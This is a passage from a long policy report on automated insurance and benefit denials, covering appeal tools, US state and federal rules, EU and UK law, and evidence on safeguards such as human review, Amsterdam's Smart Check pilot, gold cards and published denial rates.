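The model was much worse at predicting why the insurer would refuse. Its top three guesses included the right reason code, out of 67 possible codes, for only 39% of refused lines, counting the refusals it failed to flag. It also did worse with practices it had not seen in training. An office can predict some refusals without a model. About 8% of refusals in the training data occurred because the patient was enrolled in hospice care, which an office can check before billing.

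Jadoon and colleagues tested the system only on old bills, so their claim that it reduces denials remains to be shown. The system also predicts what the insurer will refuse, whether or not the refusal is justified. An office warned of a likely denial could add a missing form, or it could stop billing for a service that the insurer wrongly refuses to cover.

### Two machines and a bigger pile of paper

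Critics fear that each side's software will cancel out the other's. The physician Robert Wachter predicted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why prior authorization could become an AI ‘arms race’* that "their AI will deny our AI, and we'll go back and forth." Jeff Levin-Scherz of Harvard's school of public health added that the tools could make it easier to request unnecessary treatments. Mello mentioned a Blue Cross Blue Shield report that already links AI billing tools to much higher spending, although the report comes from insurers, who pay the bills.

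Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, worries that insurers have more resources and will escalate. She told Rogin, Mufson and Immell, in *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, that she fears insurers could use their data to single out expensive patients who won't appeal, or won't live long enough to finish, though she did not present this as something insurers are known to do. She would prefer regulation that prevents wrongful denials in the first place.

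Karau hopes that more appeals will make wrongful denials too expensive. On the earlier figures, a small increase would have little effect. If Medicare Advantage members appealed 20% of denials instead of 11.5%, an insurer's average gain from wrongly refusing a $2,000 claim would fall by only 8%. The effect is larger for small claims once the insurer's cost of answering appeals is included. If each appeal takes $75 of staff time, the insurer gains an average of about $127 from wrongly refusing a $150 claim at the current appeal rate, $111 at 20%, and $52 at 50%. Insurers could cut that cost with AI, but Mello says the law requires a person to look at every refusal, so paying a small claim would often be cheaper than fighting it.

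Appeals would therefore have to become common, and the tools are far from that scale. Claimable's 4,000 users are few next to the roughly 263,000 appeals that HealthCare.gov patients filed in 2024 alone.

A tool with many users could also help by comparing their denials. Karau told Managed Healthcare Executive's *Power to the Patients* (2025) that AI is good at inferring the unofficial rules insurers follow alongside their published policies. Counterforce sends copies of appeals to state regulators to alert them to patterns, and Claimable is considering class actions. Comparing denials could give patients some of the overview that only the insurer has now and, unlike a better-written appeal, could get a faulty rule corrected for everyone.

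### Who still has no tool

To use the tools, a claimant needs a denial letter, a copy of the plan and often medical records. Someone in intensive care may be unable to gather them, and someone whose notice came in the wrong language, as happened in Oregon, may not realize she can appeal. Karau says many people no longer own a printer, let alone a fax machine, which much of American health care still uses. Counterforce sends a truck with satellite internet, a scanner, a printer and a fax machine to churches and community centers, but only in North Carolina. Counterforce also gives small clinics grants to train staff and make time for appeals. Shah says one clinic cut the time it spends on appeals by 80%.

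Benefit claimants and renters would get less out of the same software. It works for patients because health plans are written down, insurers must give a reason, and California publishes outside reviewers' decisions. Michigan workers accused of fraud without an explanation were given no reason they could rebut, and renters with a low SafeRent score had no published formula to cite. Robodebt's targets needed old payslips, which no letter could have replaced, though software could have helped them write to their former employers for copies.

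## What does the law require of those who automate denials?

The law requires insurers to give a reason for denying a claim, which is partly why software can help patients appeal. Most such duties are older than AI, and they apply however an insurer or agency reaches its decision. Since 2023, lawmakers and regulators have added rules about the software itself. Most of these rules cover who must make the final decision and what the insurer must disclose, rather than how often the tool may be wrong.

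### Medicare Advantage and Medicaid

The federal rule most relevant to nH Predict is a 2023 Medicare Advantage regulation, which also bars insurers from being stricter than traditional Medicare. It has applied since January 1, 2024, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2024), and CMS explained it in a memo that February. Insurers may use AI in coverage decisions, but they must base each decision on the patient's circumstances. AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans* quotes the memo's example of a forbidden tool, one that relies on "a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history."

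For nursing homes, the CMS memo lets an insurer use software to predict the length of a stay, but the insurer may not stop paying because of the prediction alone and must reassess the patient first. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *§ 42.422.566 Organization determinations*, a licensed clinician who knows Medicare's coverage rules must review the case before an insurer refuses care on medical grounds.

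UnitedHealth says its process already works this way. An inspector would have to distinguish a doctor who weighed the patient's record from one who accepted the projected date, and the regulation sets no minimum review time.

In late 2024 the Biden administration proposed a further rule on bias in Medicare Advantage insurers' AI. KFF notes that the Trump administration did not finalize it. State legislatures can do little to address such bias themselves, because federal Medicare law overrides most state regulation of these plans.

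Medicaid's managed care regulation (eCFR) requires "an individual who has appropriate expertise" to make any decision to refuse or reduce a service. The regulation does not mention software, but states can add terms to their contracts with insurers, such as a duty to disclose the use of AI.

### What states demand

State legislatures have written most of the newer rules. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) counts four states that in 2025 limited insurers' use of AI to deny care, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more laws from 2026.

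| Duty | Example | What the insurer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | California bars denials of medically necessary care based solely on an algorithm | Let software recommend the denial |
| Use the patient's own record | Alabama requires decisions to reflect the patient's clinical history | Compare the patient with others as well |
| Disclose the use of AI | Utah requires insurers to tell the state, doctors and members | Keep the tool's workings from patients |
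| Allow inspection | Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect a tool at any time | Use an inaccurate tool until someone inspects it |
| Check the results | California requires insurers to review and revise tools for accuracy | Choose what error rate to tolerate |

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has been in force since January 2025. Recamara notes in *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight* that it requires a licensed person to review automated denials. But the Act is limited to denials based "solely" on software. If a doctor signs a denial that software recommended, the software was not the sole basis, even if the doctor added nothing.

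Texas went further with a 2025 law that bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly," according to the American Medical Association. Insurers may still use them for administrative support and fraud detection. A program that sorts and summarizes files could count as support and still influence the doctor considerably, so the law's effect depends on what the commissioner counts as support.

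Washington's 2026 law, in force since June 11, is more specific about the human reviewer's duties. As PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* explains, reviewers must consider the patient's clinical history, the doctor's recommendation and individual circumstances. The law covers public employees' plans and companies that manage benefits for insurers, and it makes the software subject to audit.

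Colorado General Assembly's *HB26 1139* will require insurers to tell regulators where in the review process they use AI, starting January 1, 2027. It will also require audit logs, which regulators could use to check how often reviewers disagreed with the software. A signature does not show this.

These laws mostly cover decisions about medical necessity. KFF notes that they may not cover administrative denials, such as a finding that the plan excludes the treatment. HealthCare.gov insurers rarely cite medical necessity when they deny a claim, so the laws may not cover most automated denials of payment for past care. Denials of prior authorization are probably based on medical necessity more often.

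From 2028, Illinois will restrict downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Software may flag a bill, but a person must make or review the decision to downcode it, and the insurer may not base that decision on a diagnosis code alone.

### Most workers are outside these laws

State limits on AI protect workers whose employer buys health insurance for them, but generally not workers in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process them. Two workers with cards from the same insurer can therefore have different rights.

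The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 federal law on workplace benefits, overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, except laws that regulate insurance. But it forbids states to treat a self-funded plan as an insurer, so the exception does not help that plan's members. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, according to KFF. The new Illinois law explicitly excludes these plans.

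Members of employer health plans have federal rights, including outside review of medical disputes. ERISA also requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Labor Department has not explained what this means when software is involved. Employers must act in their members' interest and monitor the companies they hire, though KFF says that members have not yet won a case against an employer on this ground. The closest case is the Labor Department's suit against UMR over bulk denials, which settled without a ruling.

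### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023, which each state's regulator can issue as its own. At least 25 states had done so by early April 2026, and Recamara later put the number at nearly 30. The bulletin covers car and home insurance as well as health, and applies to paying claims and detecting fraud.

The bulletin tells insurers to have written policies and controls, and that decisions made with AI must comply with existing laws on unfair practices and discrimination. It creates no new rights for policyholders. Regulators may ask how an insurer or its vendor built and tested a system. A regulator with those powers might find out sooner than the Illinois homeowners suing State Farm whether software scored their claims.

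Insurers have followed the bulletin unevenly. Nearly a third of the health insurers in the association's survey did not regularly test their models for bias, although the bulletin recommends it. In March 2026, 12 states began trying out a common method for examining insurers' AI, which the association aimed to extend nationwide later that year.

### Can Washington cancel the state rules?

In 2025 congressional Republicans tried and failed to ban state AI regulation for ten years. That December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money. He also asked for draft legislation that would override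 conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI. A state's rules for its own benefits agency would therefore survive, but its rules for insurers might not.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the plan depends on courts, agencies and Congress. In court, the main target was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined on April 24. This was the first time the department had joined a challenge to a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial and other disparities while permitting some discrimination meant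 to increase diversity.

Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on May 14, 2026. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about a person. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review" and correct wrong data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

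In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which it would use its power over deceptive practices against companies that secretly distort their AI's answers (Arnold & Porter, 2026). Trump had ordered the commission to explain when this federal power overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs." The privacy group EPIC (2026) replied that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. The FTC did not answer reporters who asked which state laws it thought broke federal law, according to News From The States.

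Laws that require a clinician to review denials look fairly safe from this argument, since they don't require changes to the software's output. Laws against unintended bias are more vulnerable to it, because a company may have to change its scores to comply.

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for legislation on AI in a four-page, nonbinding framework, described in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026). The framework recommends overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while keeping states' general powers, including their laws against fraud. It does not discuss insurance denials, and KFF warns that the override could cancel state protections for patients.

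In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It might not affect state rules on how insurers use a finished tool. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft that would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Later that month, major AI legislation looked unlikely to pass before the November elections, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all': Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026). Democrats have been more skeptical of overriding the states, according to Crossan and colleagues.

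The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 shields state insurance regulation from federal statutes that do not specifically concern insurance, so Congress would probably have to mention insurance to be sure of overriding state rules on denials. The insurance commissioners still objected to the executive order, saying that the uncertainty could delay protections for consumers.

### The European right to a human decision

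In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This right covers decisions by insurers, agencies and landlords. A company can make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but must then let the person contest it and get a human to step in. Governments can also authorize automated decisions by law, with safeguards.

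Article 22 covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, but the word "solely" leaves the same gap as in California. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score, and the agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank would be unable to give one. The American appeals court in the CrimSAFE case, ruling under a different law, reached nearly the opposite result and put the responsibility on the landlord.

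In February 2025 the court ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to understand which personal data the check had used and how. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

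The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, and AI that assesses risk and sets prices in life and health insurance. Developers must manage risks, check their data and design the system so that people can oversee it and guard against automation bias. Agencies and insurers must assign competent staff to that oversight and assess the system's effects on people's rights. A person harmed by a decision can ask what part the system played in it.

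These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The Act generally doesn't apply to older systems unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply. The Act doesn't list car or home insurance, and its wording on health insurance doesn't clearly cover paying claims. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging would not have counted as AI.

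### Britain and Australia

Britain loosened its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026. Organizations can now make significant automated decisions on almost any lawful basis, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person had any "meaningful" involvement. A court could therefore ask whether staff who suspend payments based on flight data alone, as HMRC's did in 2025, are meaningfully involved.

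Australia's government accepted, at least in principle, 56 of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission on Robodebt. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024, with an appeals panel for cases that raise wider issues. The panel could help with one of Robodebt's failures, in which the old tribunal kept rejecting debts based on averaged income one at a time while the scheme continued.

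From December 10, 2026, Australia will require organizations that use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects to describe the kinds of decisions in their privacy policies. This may help journalists and lawyers more than claimants, few of whom will read a privacy policy before a debt notice arrives. The government has also consulted on a general law for automated decisions by its agencies. In 2025 it introduced a bill to retrospectively validate income apportionment, another way of spreading earnings across fortnights, which the Ombudsman had found unlawful.

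### Arguments that have won

Claimants in the best-known cases relied mostly on older law. This table measures time from when the harm began, not from when the lawsuit started.

| Argument | Case | Harm began | Result | Time to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful or arbitrary formula | Robodebt | 2015 | Refunds in 2020, further compensation scheduled from October 2026 | 5 years for refunds, 11 for compensation |
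| Unlawful or arbitrary formula | Idaho care budgets | 2011 | Court ruled against the formula in 2016 | 5 years |
| Missing notice or reasons | Arkansas home care | 2016 | Court struck down the rule in 2018 | 2 years |
| Missing notice or reasons | Michigan fraud findings | 2013 | Refunds by 2017, right to damages in 2022 | 4 years for refunds, 9 for the ruling |
| Breach of contract | State Farm car valuations in Arkansas | 2021 or earlier | Jury verdict in 2025, settlement in 2026 | At least 4 years |
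| Breach of contract | UnitedHealthcare nursing home stays | 2022 | Undecided | None after 4 years |
| Discrimination | SafeRent scores | 2020 | Settlement in 2024 | Up to 4½ years |
| Discrimination | CrimSAFE | 2016 | Company won in 2026 | None after 10 years |

The successful claimants all won without having to prove that software makes more mistakes than people do. In Robodebt, they won because the law required the government to use people's actual fortnightly income and its method did not. That argument can win relief for everyone at once, because the same flaw affects every debt calculated by the method. But claimants first have to learn what the formula is, which in Idaho took a court order.

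People who challenge missing notice can win quickly because a court needs to look only at what the agency told them, but the remedy is often temporary. Arkansas, for example, lost because it had not properly announced its formula, and it introduced a new assessment the next year.

Contract claims depend on what the insurer promised in the plan document, which it can rewrite. State laws like California's make patients less dependent on that wording, because an insurer can't rewrite a statute. But these laws don't protect people in Medicare Advantage or self-funded plans, who still have to rely heavily on the wording of their plans.

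Discrimination has been the hardest argument to win in court. Claimants need data on how the tool treats different groups, but the company usually holds that data. They must also show that the tool caused the refusal. SafeRent's settlement included no finding on either point. The Dutch judges who struck down SyRI avoided the problem by ruling on its secrecy instead. The clearest official finding of discrimination came from the Dutch data protection regulator, about eight years after the tax office introduced its childcare model. The regulator could demand the tax office's files, which no parent could do.

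## Which safeguards have worked?

The most popular safeguards against wrongful automated denials are not the ones with the best evidence. Laws on automated denials mostly require insurers and agencies to follow procedures, such as having a clinician sign each refusal, and seldom include a check on whether claimants end up better off. Here, a safeguard has worked if data show that it led to fewer wrongful denials, or to quicker or fuller correction of them. The evidence is good if it shows such an improvement, mixed if it points both ways or measures only a related outcome, and absent if nobody has published a result.

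### A person in the loop

Lawmakers choose human review more often than any other safeguard, but experiments give reasons to doubt it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

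People may defer to advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. If that holds for claims reviewers, a nurse's recommendation could sway the doctor who signs the denial as much as a program's would.

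In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because they make officials comfortable with a bad tool and shift the blame to the employee who approves the decision. HMRC used staff approval this way when it told auditors that it had made no automated decisions about Child Benefit, since staff had suspended each payment. Green would require an agency to show, before it uses a tool, that its reviewers can catch the tool's mistakes.

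The best field evidence still comes from Michigan, where the state reversed fraud findings about half as often when staff had handled them, though the staff may have had easier cases.

The failures suggest what a real review needs. Cigna's doctors had too little time, at 1.2 seconds per claim. Arkansas's nurses had time but no authority to override the software's hours. NaviHealth set its case managers a target and penalized them for disagreeing with the projected date too often. Reviewers who must write down why a patient fails the rules at least have to open the file, which they don't have to do if only a signature is required.

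Reviewers also need to read the file before they see the AI's recommendation. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional judges the harder ones without an AI-written summary or recommendation. They accept that this would save less time. Compliance would also be hard to check, since fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI, and one large insurer has about 1,000 AI tools.

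Regulators could test reviewers directly. Colorado's planned audit logs may help, but a low rate of disagreement with the software could mean either that the software is good or that reviewers aren't checking its decisions. An insurer could find out which by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

### Amsterdam's trial

Amsterdam began work in 2019 on Smart Check, a tool with most of the recommended safeguards, but dropped it after trying it on real people. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find errors in more of the cases it did investigate. Investigators were finding nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. They can demand bank statements, visit applicants' homes and delay payment,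 so a needless investigation does harm even if the applicant eventually gets the money.

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out sex, nationality and age. It also left out postal codes because they can stand in for ethnicity. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and had the city run tests on the confidential data, found that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in their ordinary work. A model trained on such a set tends to flag too many applicants.

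The city then had to decide what "fair" meant. The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show why this is a real choice:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

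The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last looks worse for Dutch applicants. If the two groups make errors at different rates, a model can't equalize all the measures at once. Amsterdam chose to equalize the measure in the second row because it wanted each group to carry the same burden of needless investigations.

The first version failed on that measure, wrongly flagging people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city had also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and they were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. To correct the model, the data scientists gave less weight in training to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had made a serious error, and more weight to cases in which such an applicant had done nothing wrong. The gap mostly disappeared,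 and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding real problems. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed the excess flags by raising the cutoff score, but found the reversal harder to explain. The model had entirely replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could check whether caseworkers would have shown the same bias with the same applicants.

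The pilot had plenty of human review. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the tool in the Dutch Algorithm Register, says that one employee checked each flagged application, another investigated it and a third made the decision, and that staff were trained to avoid automation bias. The entry lists the tool as out of use but still says that the model flags applications better than staff can.

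The project manager wanted another 12 months, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city had chosen fairness and accuracy as its criteria before the pilot and held to them. It had spent about €535,000 on the tool, which it had expected to save €2.4 million a year. UnitedHealthcare, by contrast, tentatively approved its authorization model a month after learning that the model raised the denial rate.

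Amsterdam's experience is good evidence that a live trial can catch bias that laboratory tests miss, though it is one trial in one city. The tool passed the bias test on past applications but failed within months on new ones. The trial didn't make the city's decisions fairer, because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. A promised report on that bias has been delayed several times. In March 2022, the city's advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked it to drop the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

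### Outside review without asking

Patients who lose an internal appeal usually have to ask for an independent review. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically send the file to an independent reviewer. CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* gives the reviewer 72 hours for urgent cases, 30 days for most other care the patient is still waiting for and 60 days for bills.

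The reviewer almost always agrees with the insurer. In 2022 it received 165,000 cases and found for the patient in 3% of them, about 5,000, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*. The 2022 share was down from 7.1% in 2016 and ranged from 1.7% for medical equipment to 6.3% for emergency room visits.

Independent reviewers elsewhere overturn denials far more often. In California, New York, Oregon and Washington, they overturned 46% of 51,236 denials between 2019 and 2023, according to *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* (Becker's Payer Issues). In New York, the share of appealed denials overturned rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, according to Healthcare Dive.

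Medicare's reviewer sees different cases because insurers have already given in on most of the strong ones, so the gap doesn't show that the reviewer is too lenient with insurers. In 2022 patients and doctors filed about 330,000 appeals over prior authorization, and MedPAC (2025) found that insurers granted 82.3% of them in full. That left at most about 58,000 for the reviewer, about a third of its caseload. Much of the rest must have been other disputes, such as bills for past care or extras like dental and vision cover.

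Automatic outside review may help patients mainly by making insurers more careful when they answer the first appeal. In 2025 large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% on HealthCare.gov, where no case goes to an outside reviewer automatically. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports these figures and notes that HHS OIG has suggested this explanation. But the three programs cover different people and different care, and company policy also matters. UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed Medicaid refusals without automatic review, while the other large Medicaid insurers reversed between 22% and 48%.

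Losing an appeal at outside review also lowers an insurer's star rating. An insurer can protect its rating by denying fewer people, or by denying just as many and giving in to those who appeal. The record since 2016 fits the second strategy at least as well as the first. Outside reviewers' reversal rate fell by more than half, but insurers themselves reversed 75% of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016 and more than 80% in every year from 2019 to 2024, the latest year with comparable figures. The Commonwealth Fund suggests a more favorable explanation, that insurers got better at applying Medicare's rules.

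Automatic review probably gets more appealed denials corrected, and it requires no effort from the patient. But it starts only after a first appeal, and patients never file one for 88.5% of prior authorization denials.

### Gold cards

Texas tried to prevent denials with a 2021 law that lets doctors provide a particular service without asking state-regulated insurers for permission if at least 90% of their requests for it are approved. Doctors call the exemption a gold card. Regulators first proposed that insurers assess only doctors with 20 or more requests in six months, then cut the minimum to five, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Health Plans Begin Implementing Prior Auth Exemption Process*.

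Only 3% of doctors and other providers qualified for an exemption under Texas's gold card law, the state's insurance department testified in 2025, as MDedge reported. Part of the reason may be that many doctors make few requests. A doctor with five requests can't have even one refused, since four out of five is only 80%, below the required rate. If each request has a 95% chance of approval, all five will be approved only 77% of the time. A doctor with four requests for a service isn't assessed, and many would fall short because requests are counted separately for each insurer and service. Some doctors may also have qualified without knowing it. One told the Texas Medical Association's magazine, in *Shielding the Gold Card Law*, that no insurer had ever contacted his practice about the exemption.

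Gold cards also have a built-in flaw as a remedy for wrongful denials. A doctor whose sound requests an insurer keeps refusing will have too low an approval rate to get the exemption, unless the insurer counts reversals on appeal as approvals. The patients who most need protection from a bad reviewer may therefore get it last. The 3% figure measures how few doctors the law reached, not how many denials the exemptions prevented or whether exempt doctors ordered more needless care.

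### Publishing the denial rate

Since March 31, 2026, most insurers that work for federal health programs have had to publish the share of prior authorization requests they refuse, the share of appeals they lose and how long their decisions take. The 2024 regulation that requires this relies on people comparing the figures when they choose a plan. Much of the information was already available to researchers for Medicare Advantage, but it is new for HealthCare.gov and Medicaid managed care.

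KFF collected the first reports from 14 large insurers. The insurers refused 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care and 18% on HealthCare.gov. In Medicare Advantage, the rate ranged from 5% at Elevance to 17% at UnitedHealth. KFF weighted these percentages by enrollment, so comparing them with the 2024 totals can't show whether the refusal rate rose or fell.

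Shoppers would struggle to use the reports. Insurers had to post percentages but not the number of requests. An insurer that refuses 5% of 1,000 requests and one that refuses 20% of 250 both refuse 50 requests. KFF couldn't find CVS's HealthCare.gov figures. Cigna's brief CMS disclosure for 2025 shows that it refused 27% of standard requests, lost 35% of appeals, and took a median of zero days to answer but an average of almost four. Some patients therefore waited much longer than the median, but the page doesn't show how many, or for what care.

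In July 2026 CMS told insurers to stop posting the reports where ordinary website visitors can't find them. It has also proposed requiring insurers to publish the number of requests, but not a breakdown by type of care. A bill in Congress would go further for Medicare Advantage by making insurers report how many requests they approve or refuse with the help of technology such as AI. That would supply part of the comparison MACPAC looked for and couldn't find.

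Massachusetts has used such data more directly. In 2025 the state required insurers to report detailed figures for each type of service, including the number of requests. It identified services that doctors requested very often and insurers nearly always approved, then banned prior authorization for a wide range of care within an insurer's network, including physical therapy and scans for cancer patients. An insurer can't wrongly refuse a scan in advance if the scan needs no approval, though it could still dispute the bill. The ban is too new for figures on its effects. The state could impose it because its regulator had detailed data and the power to change the rules, neither of which depends on patients reading denial rates.

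### The insurers' promise

In June 2025 dozens of insurers made six promises to the Trump administration, including requiring prior authorization less often, answering requests faster and explaining refusals clearly. In April 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Health Plans Reduce Prior Authorization, Support Continuity of Care* reported that leading insurers had eliminated 11% of prior authorizations, or 6.5 million. Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026) notes that this figure and the cut of more than 15% in Medicare Advantage come from trade groups' survey of their own members.

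These numbers conflict with the government's. Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024, and 15% of that is 7.9 million, more than the 6.5 million reported for all kinds of insurance combined. The survey must have used a smaller base, perhaps because it covered fewer insurers or services. The wording has also changed. In slides for state regulators in June, AHIP and BCBSA (2026), the two trade groups, forecast that the insurers' efforts "will result in" about 11% fewer prior authorizations in 2026.

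Even a real cut in prior authorization might not reduce wrongful denials. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and refuses 80. If it drops the requirement for 150 requests that it always approved, doctors save a lot of paperwork, but the insurer still refuses 80 people. Its published denial rate rises from 8% to 9.4%, so the pledge could make its public figures look worse. A year after the announcement, KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* found that AHIP hadn't revealed which services insurers had dropped.

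Progress on the other promises was uneven. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, had spoken of public dashboards, but none existed. Eight insurers that signed the pledge did not sign the April update on standard electronic requests, though after reporters asked, one of them, EmblemHealth, said it would. The pledge does not stop an insurer from approving care and then refusing to pay. Jocelyn Austin, of Amherst, New York, got approval for a stay at an addiction treatment center and later received a bill for more than $12,000. Her insurer said the care she received didn't match what it had authorized and that the records didn't support the bill.

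The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* points out that insurers promised cuts to prior authorization only "as appropriate" for their local markets, so each insurer sets its own goal. AHIP replies that insurers are still carrying out the commitments, some of which aren't due until January 2027. So far there is no evidence that the pledge has reduced wrongful denials.

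### Paying first, proving first

HMRC ran something close to an experiment on whether an agency should check its own records before asking a claimant for proof. When staff checked payroll records before suspending Child Benefit, 39% of the suspended parents turned out to be eligible. After HMRC moved that check to the end, the figure was 59%. Other things also changed, including the staff and the length of travel history searched, but the payroll check alone later cleared more than a fifth of the families without requiring a form. This is good evidence that checking payroll records first is a cheap way to avoid suspending eligible claimants.

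HMRC now also keeps paying while it waits for a family to reply. In 2025, Child Benefit was about £26 a week for a first child and £17 for each further one. Paying all 9,010 ineligible families for four more weeks would have cost about £0.9 million if each had one child, or £1.6 million if each had two, against estimated savings of £60 million. More than 14,000 eligible families would have had an extra month to reply before losing any money. The trade-off would be worse for a larger benefit, or where most of the people flagged are ineligible and the agency can't recover what it paid.

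Idaho's settlement protected people's care budgets until the state had a new formula, so the state, which controlled how long the work took, bore the cost of delay. In Australia, the Royal Commission's proposal to stop collecting a debt during a dispute also addresses who bears that cost.

Moving the burden of proof back to the agency corrects more cases. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud findings this way, though it probably also let off some people who had hidden wages. The Dutch compensation program went furthest in the claimants' favor, and according to NRC's sources at least 20,000 of the parents it paid were not victims. A state that has wrongly accused people for years may reasonably prefer to err this way, but doing so is expensive. Asking for the right evidence at the start would have cost both governments much less.

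### Fines, court orders and switching it off

Penalties work only if they are large compared with the gain from a wrongful denial, and when few people appeal, even a fine equal to the claim can be far too small. Medicare's pilot with AI vendors cuts a vendor's fee by at most 10% for poor quality, though taking back the whole fee after a successful appeal is a stronger incentive. The star rating is the closest thing to a penalty with a track record, and it seems to have led insurers to give in sooner.

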